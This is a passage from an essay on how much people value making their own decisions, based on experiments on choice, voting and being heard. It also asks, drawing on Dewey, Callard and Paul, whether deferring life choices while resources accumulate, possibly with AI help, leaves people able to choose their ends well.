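They also gave up choice more readily when both jobs paid less than $5. Across pay differences of $1 to $4, they took the job with choice 38% of the time if both jobs paid more than $5 and 30% of the time if both paid less.

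These students appear to have valued choice far more than the participants who could choose between lotteries. They were about evenly split when the job with choice paid $1 and the other paid $2. But the pay in this part was imaginary, and the manager who gave orders was also rude. Students rated him much lower for fairness and for making them feel accepted and capable, so many may have taken the other job to avoid him rather than to keep a choice. In the sales experiment, 64 of the students also had a computer that made some of the decisions at random. Their satisfaction with its results mostly did not differ significantly from their satisfaction with either manager's.

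Obeying had also earned the students less in the card game. The domineering manager sent them to all four decks equally often, which works out to about $4.17 a card based on the decks' listed averages. A student who was free to choose could settle on the best deck, which averaged $8.47. The job offers fixed the pay in advance, so this difference should no longer have mattered, but the students had just spent more than 200 draws learning to associate freedom with better cards.

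DeCaro and colleagues infer that people pay less attention to how a decision is made when they fear a loss. They cite a national survey after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which Americans who felt more threatened were more willing to give up civil liberties for security. If this inference is right, people who fear losing to a rival would be especially willing to hand decisions to an AI, the situation Christiano's strategy-stealing argument describes. They might still care about deciding, however, and want the decisions back once the danger had passed.

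DeCaro and colleagues report that most voters in a 1997 study refused to sell their right to vote at any price, although a single vote has almost no effect on an election. In another study, 82% of people preferred to leave it to fate rather than choose which of two sick children would receive the only available bone marrow. The same person could easily give both answers, so it makes little sense to look for one general figure for how much a person values deciding.

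### Differences between countries

Most participants in early experiments of this kind lived in Western countries, and psychologists often suggest that people elsewhere care less about individual choice. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, measured how much people prefer to choose for themselves, using large samples of the general population in nine countries. They found the preference widespread but much stronger in some countries than in others. The differences were not related to how individualistic a country's culture was. There was some evidence linking them to "power distance", the degree to which people accept unequal power, but nine countries are too few to settle that.

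Within each country, people who placed more value on self-reliance and personal identity had a stronger preference for choosing. This agrees with the results from France and Japan.

People may value choice for others as well as for themselves. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, who compared sets of options as spectators with no stake of their own. An overwhelming majority gave freedom some value in itself. Most judged how much freedom a set offered by counting its options. Counting ignores how different the options are, so many respondents may have been valuing something that would make little difference to anybody's life. They also gave up nothing by favouring freedom, so the survey is good evidence that the value is common but poor evidence that it is strong.

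### Different rules with the same result

*Purely procedural preferences* (2019) tests whether people care about rules even when the rules should make no difference to what anyone gets. Pairs of players could divide money in three ways. In a dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has no say. In an ultimatum game, the second player sees the offer and can refuse it, leaving both with nothing. In a yes-no game, the second player must accept or refuse the offer before seeing it.

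Suppose Sam would offer an even split in all three games and expects Jo to accept it, so Sam expects 50% every time. The games differ only in what Jo knows and whether she can refuse. The researchers collected each player's strategy and beliefs, and designed the games so that every existing economic model of preferences predicts that players will be indifferent between them. Many of those models allow for a dislike of inequality or a wish to repay kindness.

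The players still preferred some procedures to others. Their preferences were linked to how far they appealed to equal basic rights in their moral judgements, which supports the idea that they cared about who had a say. Their preferences were also linked to how simple and efficient they thought each game was. Someone who prefers a game because it is easy to follow cares about the process, but her preference is no reason to think she would mind if an AI played it for her.

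### Having a vote and using it

The best-known evidence about taking part in public decisions comes from Switzerland, where cantons differ in how far citizens can vote directly on laws and spending. In *Beyond outcomes*, Frey and Stutzer (2005) asked whether these rights make people happier, apart from the effects of the policies they lead to. They compared Swiss citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same policies but cannot vote. Foreign residents can therefore benefit from the results of the process but not from taking part, as Frey and Stutzer explained in a 2002 draft.

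The method subtracts one difference from another. Suppose, with invented figures, that Swiss citizens rate their life satisfaction at 8.4 out of 10 in cantons with strong voting rights and 8.0 in cantons with weak ones, while foreigners rate theirs at 7.7 and 7.5. The foreigners' difference of 0.2 would reflect better policies. The citizens' difference is 0.4, so the remaining 0.2 would be procedural utility.

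Frey and Stutzer concluded that the right to participate made people happier, by giving them a feeling of self-determination and influence, but that actually participating did not. This fits Walker's view that patients need the opportunity to choose, whether or not they use it. The finding is also good news for someone who wants to save now and decide later, since keeping a right to vote takes much less time than going to meetings.

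The subtraction works only if citizens and foreigners benefit equally from good policies, and they may not. Politicians need citizens' votes, so strong voting rights could lead them to spend more on what citizens want and no more on what foreigners want. Foreigners also choose where to live, and those who settle in a canton with strong rights may differ from those who settle elsewhere. Life satisfaction is a single number that reflects health, marriage and income, among other things. Even a citizen who enjoys having influence may enjoy it mainly because she believes it gets her better roads.

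An experiment can avoid the problem that people choose where they live. For *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), the economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose local development projects either at meetings of representatives or by direct vote. The two methods led to fairly similar projects, but villagers who had a direct vote were much more satisfied. They also knew more about the projects and said they were more willing to contribute to them.

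The villagers who voted in Olken's experiment may have been happier because they had taken part, which would make this a strong case of people valuing a process apart from its result. But they also thought the projects would benefit them more, so they may have been happier because they assumed that a vote would pick a better project. Neither the random assignment nor the similarity of the projects can separate these explanations, because villagers could believe that the vote had picked a better project even if it had not.

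### Being heard

Many people take part in decisions they do not make, as when a plaintiff gives her account and a judge decides. In a 1993 study that Frey and colleagues treat as a leading example of procedural utility, Allan Lind and his co-authors followed real litigants whose cases went to arbitration. The court then ordered an award, and each side could accept it or go to trial.

Litigants were more likely to accept the arbitration award if it was large compared with their original demand, and if they thought the outcome favourable. But whether they thought the arbitration had been fair mattered much more. Frey and colleagues explain this by people's need for respect, which a fair hearing can meet even when they lose.

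The litigants had a more practical reason to care about fairness, however. Few people can tell what a broken contract is worth. A litigant who has had a careful hearing may take that as evidence that the award is probably about right and that a trial would produce much the same figure. Lind and his co-authors suggest something like this in their subtitle, which calls procedural fairness a "decision heuristic", or rule of thumb. It is also possible that litigants who were pleased with their awards described the arbitration more kindly afterwards.

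In a 2006 study that DeCaro and colleagues describe, retirees compared two hypothetical investment plans. One promised average returns and a chance to discuss their needs and worries with an adviser. The other promised above-average returns and no discussion. The plan with the adviser was chosen by 62%, which suggests that some retirees would give up some money to be heard. But a retiree could also sensibly expect an adviser who knows her needs to choose investments that suit her better, whatever the average return.

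An earlier experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) comes closer to separating the motives. They set 179 students a work target. Some students could give their opinion beforehand, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change the target, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

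Speaking afterwards could not improve the target, so the students must have valued something else about being heard. The further rise in perceived fairness among students who spoke beforehand could come from hope for a better target or from a wish to influence it. The experiment measured opinions about fairness, and no one had to give anything up, so it does not show how much being heard was worth to the students.

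### What people would leave to an AI

In most of these experiments, the alternative to choosing was to let a stranger, a coin or an unpleasant manager decide, none of which was better at the task than the participant. DeCaro and colleagues mention older research in which people who wanted to avoid painful electric shocks preferred to hand control to a partner who performed better. Patients may leave decisions to their doctors for a similar reason.

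Researchers have begun to survey people about AI in the same way. Simon Friis and James Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, asked 2,357 Americans about automating 940 occupations. Given what AI could do at the time, people supported automating 30% of them. Support rose to 58% when the researchers described an AI that outperformed human workers at lower cost. People thought it would be morally wrong to use AI, however well it performed, in 12% of the occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership.

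Much of the opposition was therefore distrust of AI's abilities, and it disappeared when the researchers asked people to imagine a better system. A process-based value is most likely to explain the opposition in the smaller group of occupations. Even there, people were judging as members of the public. A man who wants a human priest at his mother's funeral may not want to conduct the service himself. He values receiving care from a person, and he could have that while leaving nearly every decision in his own life to software.

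In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations how much they would want an AI to do particular tasks in their own jobs if it could do them completely. The workers were in favour for 46% of the tasks. Many wanted to get rid of routine work to have more time for work they thought more valuable, so they wanted to choose what they do as well as to do less.

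In interviews for the same study, the most common worry was that AI was not accurate or reliable enough. Workers who had concerns mentioned this about twice as often as losing their jobs, and a smaller group mentioned the lack of human qualities such as a personal touch or creative control. A worker who distrusts AI may not really accept the supposition that it can do the whole task. If she says she wants to keep writing her own reports, it may be because she enjoys writing them, fears for her job, or expects to have to correct the AI's mistakes.

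Surveys also have a more general weakness as a guide to what people would give up. A person who tells a survey that humans must always make the important decisions has not said how much worse a decision she would accept in return. Answers to questionnaires are also often weakly related to behaviour. Freundt and colleagues gave some of their participants five standard psychological measures, including one of desire for control, and none was significantly related to what people would pay to choose, though most of these questionnaires ask how much control people feel they have rather than how much they want.

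### Telling a value from a belief about results

A premium of 5% or even 17% is much smaller than the gain from waiting in the earlier example, where a woman's 100 units doubled. If the premium were that small for every decision, someone who could double her resources by letting an AI decide for her would usually do so. But these figures come from lottery choices that took seconds and affected small sums, and nobody has shown that the premium for choosing a child's school is similar.

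An experiment could vary how good the alternative is to separate a person's wish to decide from her belief that she decides better. Suppose Maria has to find a care home for her father, and an AI that knows his needs could choose one instead. Let *a* be how much worse she expects the AI's choice to be than her own, measured in money, and let *d* be the amount she values making the choice herself. The least she would accept to let the AI choose is then *a* + *d*.

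| What Maria expects from the AI | Her price if deciding is worth nothing to her | Her price if deciding is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A choice worth 20 less than hers | 20 | 30 |
| An equally good choice | 0 | 10 |
| A choice worth 20 more than hers | She would pay 20 | She would pay 10 |

If researchers asked Maria only about an AI that she expected to choose worse than she would, they would learn that she wanted to decide but not why. They need to know how much she would give up to decide when she expects the AI to choose as well as she would. Freundt and colleagues created this situation by making the options themselves equal, which is easy with lotteries but nearly impossible with care homes. With a range of AI systems of known quality, researchers could find the point where she expects the AI to match her on decisions that matter more.

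They would have to measure what Maria expects, because telling her that an AI is good does not make her believe it. They could show her its past choices, ask her to predict how families would rate its next ones, and pay her for accurate predictions. They could also offer her an equally good human expert. If she asked for more money to let the AI choose than the expert, even when she expected equally good results from both, the difference would reflect a dislike of AI rather than a wish to decide.

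The same approach could improve on the village experiment. Before the projects began, researchers could give every village the same independent estimate of each project's value and then ask villagers what they expected to gain. If those who had voted were still more satisfied than others who expected the same gain, it would be much harder to attribute the difference to a belief that voting picks better projects.

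No experiment has followed people for decades after they gave up their decisions. The closest evidence is research cited by DeCaro and colleagues, which found that self-employed people are more satisfied with their work than employees with similar earnings and workloads. Some of them have worked for themselves for most of their lives. But they chose to, and most other workers choose a steady job, so the comparison may mainly show that people who like independence seek it out.

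A longer test could be useful without lasting twenty years. Researchers could offer people a real contract under which an AI of proven quality manages some part of their lives, such as their savings or medical appointments, and compare how much they ask to be paid to sign for one year, five years or twenty. If people asked for far more than twenty times as much for twenty years as for one, the pennies that participants paid to pick a lottery would be a very poor guide to what the couple would lose by accepting the trustee's offer.

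## Whether ends can be chosen well after a long wait

Anyone who signed a twenty-year contract of that kind would still have to choose her ends when it ended. The decide-later plan assumes that she would be at least as able to choose then as she is now. That assumption could fail if she developed dementia, but she could also stay in perfect health for twenty years and learn nothing about what is worth wanting.

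The calculation that favored waiting assumed that the woman with 100 units would learn which goal was right while she waited. If she is still only 50% likely to pick the right goal after her money has doubled, waiting is worth ½ × 200 = 100 instead of 200, and her whole gain over guessing today comes from interest.

Several philosophers think people learn what is worth wanting mainly by pursuing things. If they are right, by following the plan she postpones the activity that would have taught her how to choose.

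### Ends that change in use

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that most moral theories wrongly treat an end as a fixed point outside an activity, and the activity as the way to get there. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, he argues that people threw and shot on impulse before they had anything to aim at. They noticed the results, liked some of them, and then made targets so that shooting would be more interesting. He adds that a sailor heads for a harbour, but reaching it only marks where he stops sailing and starts doing something else.

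Dewey writes in *Aims in Education*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), that an aim begins as "a mere tentative sketch." Trying to achieve it tests its worth and usually reveals something the person had overlooked, so she revises it. If somebody else gives her a finished end, she can't use what happens along the way to correct it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow at one end, and her balance is poor, so the lake now seems less attractive. She couldn't have known how much she wanted to reach the lake until she knew what getting there would involve. For Dewey, judging something valuable is a kind of prediction that if you act in a certain way, you will value the result. You test the prediction by acting on it.

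Critics have objected that she needs some fixed end to judge the results by, or she could go on revising forever. Dewey answers that she always takes some things for granted while she questions others. At the ditch she doesn't ask whether breaking her leg would matter, though she could ask that another day.

On this view, someone who only gathers means for twenty years has not tested any ends. Dewey also suspected that such people never stop gathering. In a later chapter of *Human Nature and Conduct*, he points out that the future will one day be the present, and asks whether we should then put off its value as well. He applies this even to building a house, which most people do to live in it. The builder may die or have to move before he finishes, so Dewey thinks he should treat the work of building as an end.

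Dewey's argument seems overstated. A man can dislike every day of building a house and still be right to do it, because he has lived in houses before and knows the value of a dry bedroom. Dewey's own account of how people learn makes it sensible to save for an end one has already tried, so his argument counts only against saving for an end one has never tried.

### The learner and the saver

Helen and Martin are both thirty and vaguely thinking of learning the violin. Helen pays £2,000 a year for lessons and practises for an hour every evening. Martin spends that hour working instead, which earns him £6,000 a year. He saves this and the £2,000 he isn't spending on lessons, at 5% interest. When they are fifty, he has about £265,000, and she has 7,300 hours of practice and an ordinary violin.

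Martin can now afford a much better violin than hers and the best teacher in town. He may have waited too long to play well, but suppose he could still learn as quickly as he would have at thirty. The two would still differ in what they know about what they want.

Helen started out wanting to play showy solos at parties. After two years, she found she dreaded playing alone but loved playing second violin in an amateur quartet. By forty, she most wanted to play an inner part just loudly enough to make the tune above it sound right. She could not have wanted that at thirty because she didn't know it was something she could want. Martin, at fifty, still imagines playing at parties.

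Helen might have discovered that she hated the violin. If she had given up after two years, it would have cost her £16,000 in lessons and lost pay, and she could have tried something else at thirty-two. Martin would make the same discovery at fifty-two. Waiting has made the experiment easier for him to afford, but he still has to do it.

He might also guess correctly, without any experiment, that he would enjoy quartets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a novice and a connoisseur who like the same thing. The connoisseur knows which features she likes, and she has tried enough similar things to be fairly confident that nothing she notices later will put her off. Martin's guess could be as accurate as Helen's judgement, but he has much less reason to stake £265,000 on it.

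In *Experience & Education*, Dewey says that perhaps the greatest mistake in teaching is to suppose that people learn only what they are studying. Pupils also pick up lasting likes and dislikes, which he thinks often matter more than the lesson. After twenty years of evening work, Martin may also have learned to see a free hour as £16 lost, which would make it hard to take up something that pays nothing. But plenty of people who worked long hours take happily to hobbies when they retire, so this doesn't always happen.

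### Working towards a value one does not yet have

The philosopher Agnes Callard calls what Helen did "aspiration". An aspirant works to care about something whose value she does not yet fully grasp. *Proleptic Reasons* (Callard, 2016) describes such a person as aware that her appreciation is defective and trying to improve it.

One of Callard's examples is two students in a music class. One wants a good grade and would be content to get it without ever enjoying a symphony. The other wants to appreciate music but doesn't yet, so she promises herself chocolate if she keeps listening. She also wants the grade, but would refuse any way of getting it that did not help her appreciate the music.

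In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) argues that Martin could not acquire the same appreciation by careful thought. Suppose he reflects on how much he values friendship and concentration, and concludes that he ought to value chamber music. He now has a new belief about what he ought to value, but he still doesn't care about chamber music.

She adapts a deeper puzzle from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values someone already has, he has only worked out what he was already committed to. If it doesn't, acquiring it seems to be something that happened to him rather than something he did. Callard's solution is that an aspirant takes guidance from the person she is trying to become. Helen judges her playing by standards she only half understands, and understands them better as she plays. Teachers, parents and lovers can help with this work, but Callard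 thinks they can't do it for the aspirant.

On Minds Almost Meeting, a podcast that Callard hosts with the economist Robin Hanson, a simpler suggestion is that someone may first decide that classical music has value and then learn more of its details. If so, Martin could learn the details whenever he liked. Callard resists dividing the process in two, because it is mysterious how anyone could see so much value in music before knowing the details.

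Other philosophers doubt that aspiration is as unusual as Callard claims. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, recalls hating running but liking the fresh air and the chance to clear his mind. Running became easier as he kept at it, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. At each stage he had ordinary reasons to run. He didn't fully understand his goal at first, but people seldom do, even in something as ordinary as arguing with a friend about who is at fault.

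Katsafanas may well be right that this requires no special kind of reason. But his story is still a problem for the saver. He came to enjoy some features of running, such as holding himself to a course despite the pain, only after he had been running for some time, and he would not have discovered them by spending twenty years saving money to run.

### Experiences that nobody can value beforehand

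L. A. Paul, another philosopher, makes the more radical claim that we can't know the value of some experiences before we have them. A person who has never tasted durian, a strong-smelling fruit, cannot learn what it tastes like from a description. Having a first child is like this on a far larger scale, and it may also change what the parent cares about. A woman comparing having a child with not having one can't yet know how much she would value having one, and the preferences she would use to judge it may change after the birth.

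Thinking longer would not supply the missing value. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. She does not conclude that the woman should hurry. But a woman can ask herself that question as well at thirty as at forty, so if Paul is right, she has one less reason to wait, and the timing depends on the biological deadline.

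Callard thinks this makes the change too sudden. As Thomason describes Callard's view in *Aspiration*, would-be parents do not step off a cliff. They imagine having children, and they watch and spend time with other people's children, so they decide to go ahead partway through a longer change. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration* says one assumption Callard rejects is that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed, after which the change runs its course. The decide-later plan has much the same structure, with one big choice at the end of a long preparation.

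### Whether education is a kind of waiting

The teenager in Forethought's essay on viatopia, who gets an education to keep her options open, looks like a successful example of deciding later.

Suppose a girl of eleven could receive all her qualifications at once and then sleep until she was eighteen. The same universities and employers would be willing to take her, but she would have to choose between them with an eleven-year-old's idea of what chemists and lawyers do. Taking part in her education would have helped her choose, because she would have done experiments in a laboratory, argued a case she didn't believe in, and discovered that she can't stand the sight of blood.

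Dewey spent much of his career attacking schools that treated education as waiting. In *Preparation, Unfolding, and Formal Discipline*, another chapter of *Democracy and Education*, he argues that children who have to prepare for something unknown to them lose the energy they would bring to something that mattered to them now. They put the work off because the future is far away, and teachers resort to threats and prizes. Dewey later added that this kind of schooling usually fails even as preparation, because facts that pupils learn in isolation stay in a "water-tight compartment" and are available to them in an examination but not in ordinary life.

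He accepted preparing children for the future but objected to making it the main motive for what they do today. Some schooling does resemble saving. Reading and arithmetic, like money, are useful for almost any purpose, and a child who finds them dull will probably be glad of them later.

The teenager's example therefore supports a plan in which people keep trying things while they leave the largest questions open. It gives little support to one in which they gather first and start living afterwards. MacAskill's proposal could be either, depending on how people spend their days. If they raise children, make music and run their towns during a long reflection, they will be learning what they want, but if they mostly debate, they may be more like Martin reading about chamber music.

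MacAskill's lost travellers can see a lake from a hill, which is an advantage he does not mention. Helen could not have known what she would come to love about playing in a quartet until she had played in one.

### Reflection with help from AI

Martin could think it through with an AI. By the time he is fifty, it might know him better than his friends do and have records of thousands of people who took up an instrument.

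In the comments under his essay, Christiano distinguishes what people say they want from what they actually want. He thinks we can't hope for a better guide to what a person actually wants than what they would say after some ideal process of reflection, because any better method could be added to that process. If a month in a monastery would improve Martin's judgement, the ideal process includes one. Christiano admits that the person who emerges could still be selfish and opposed to what the original person valued, and that perhaps no process would get it right.

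He could answer Dewey in the same way, by including six years of violin lessons in the process, but then somebody has to take the lessons. His reply becomes a defence of a long period of trying things, with the largest commitments left until later. The gathering could continue during that period.

The alternative is for an AI to predict the result. Issa Rice, one of the commenters, points out that "reflection" could mean that a person does the thinking or that an AI works out what she would conclude. Prediction is much faster. Suppose an AI tells Martin, correctly, that after six years he would love the viola. He needn't waste time on the piano, but in Callard's terms he has only learned what he would come to value and does not value it yet. Rice adds that people will disagree with their reflective selves about many things, or there would be no point in reflecting. Martin would probably be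 annoyed if the AI immediately spent his savings on a fine viola.

### Small trials and other people's lives

A more modest reply is that Martin could borrow a violin for a month and talk to violinists. Katsafanas notes that a beginner can point to people she respects who value music and try to see what they see in it.

Low-stakes trials are good for finding out what people will dislike straight away. They are less reliable for goods that appear slowly. A month of violin lessons, for example, gives a beginner little sense of what it is like to play well. Some trials also leave out the thing that matters. Babysitting gives a woman some idea of how tired she would be as a mother, but she is responsible for the child for only one evening. A couple can live together for a year and find out whether they get on without learning what it is like to have promised to stay.

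Other people's reports have similar limits. Even if nine in ten parents are glad they had children, a woman deciding whether to have them still does not know which group she would join. The nine may also be glad partly because having children changed what they cared about, and she has to decide with the values she has now.

Still, most people choose careers and spouses with no better evidence than this, and many choose well. Recommending such trials concedes Dewey's main point, but a saver who spent one evening a week on them would lose little money and know far more at fifty than Martin does.

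### When the choosers are a later generation

If a society waits for a century, the grandchildren of the people who started saving will make the choice, and their values will probably differ. Christiano worries little about values changing between generations, and the plan gives some support for his attitude. People who are saving because they don't know what they want have no settled ends for their grandchildren to abandon. If the grandchildren choose differently because they have thought for longer, the plan has worked as intended. Many parents would also rather their children made up their own minds.

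This is reassuring about changes that come from reflection or experience. But suppose for a hundred years the best-paid and most admired people were those who gathered resources fastest. Their grandchildren might come to want growth for its own sake, without anyone having found a reason to.

Christiano is less comfortable with another part of the plan, and admits that it may be hard to separate humans as the source of values from humans as the object of them. People are the source because an AI would ask them what to do with the resources it had gathered, and the object because much of what they want concerns how human lives go. Keeping people in cold storage might protect them until the AI could consult them, but it would be a terrible life for them.

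If Dewey and Callard are right, the two are even harder to separate, because living makes people better sources on what they value. Helen learned to value her quartet by being part of it. If an AI kept her safe and idle until she was fifty so it could ask her then what she wanted, she would give the answer she could have given at thirty.

### What would settle the question

Much depends on whether people can learn what is worth wanting through study and simulation, or have to live with real stakes to learn it. For example, suppose the woman with two possible goals could raise her chance of choosing the right one to 90% by using 10 of her 100 units to try things now.

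| What she does | Units to spend later | Chance of choosing the right goal | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits and learns nothing | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Spends 10 on trials and saves 90 | 180 | 90% | 162 |
| Waits and learns enough by study alone | 200 | 81% | 162 |
| Waits and learns everything by study alone | 200 | 100% | 200 |

If free study could make her more than 81% likely to choose correctly, she should skip the trials. Otherwise she should pay for them.

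Researchers could measure something like this for ordinary activities. They could recruit 300 people who had never played an instrument and ask each to predict how much they would care about the violin after two years of lessons. Before predicting, a third would read and talk to a well-informed AI, a third would use a realistic simulator, and a third would have ten real lessons. All 300 would then take lessons for two years. If the readers predicted as accurately as those who had taken ten lessons, Martin could have done most of his choosing without trying things first.

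The results would need careful interpretation, because people often grow fond of whatever they have worked hard at. To test for this, researchers could randomly assign other volunteers to the violin or pottery. If nearly all the volunteers in each group became convinced that their own activity suited them best, much of what looks like discovering a value would be habit. Dewey's and Callard's case against waiting would then be weaker, since Martin could form an equally good attachment to almost anything at fifty.

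Simulation is harder to assess when an experience is valuable partly because its stakes are real. If a woman knows that a simulated child is not hers, she learns no more than she would from babysitting. If she doesn't know, she has to live through the years as if they were real, and she may be horrified when they end. An AI might instead run a detailed model of her through ten years of motherhood in an afternoon and report the values the model ended up with. That would be better evidence than she could get from any friend, but she would still be hearing about someone else's experience.

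Study helps least with ends that nobody has yet pursued. Katsafanas observes that all Callard's aspirants have models to follow, because other people already love music or practise medicine. A society choosing what to do with the resources of other star systems would have no such models, and an AI would have no records of how earlier attempts turned out. Some people would have to start trying the new ways of living, on a small scale, before everyone else decided.
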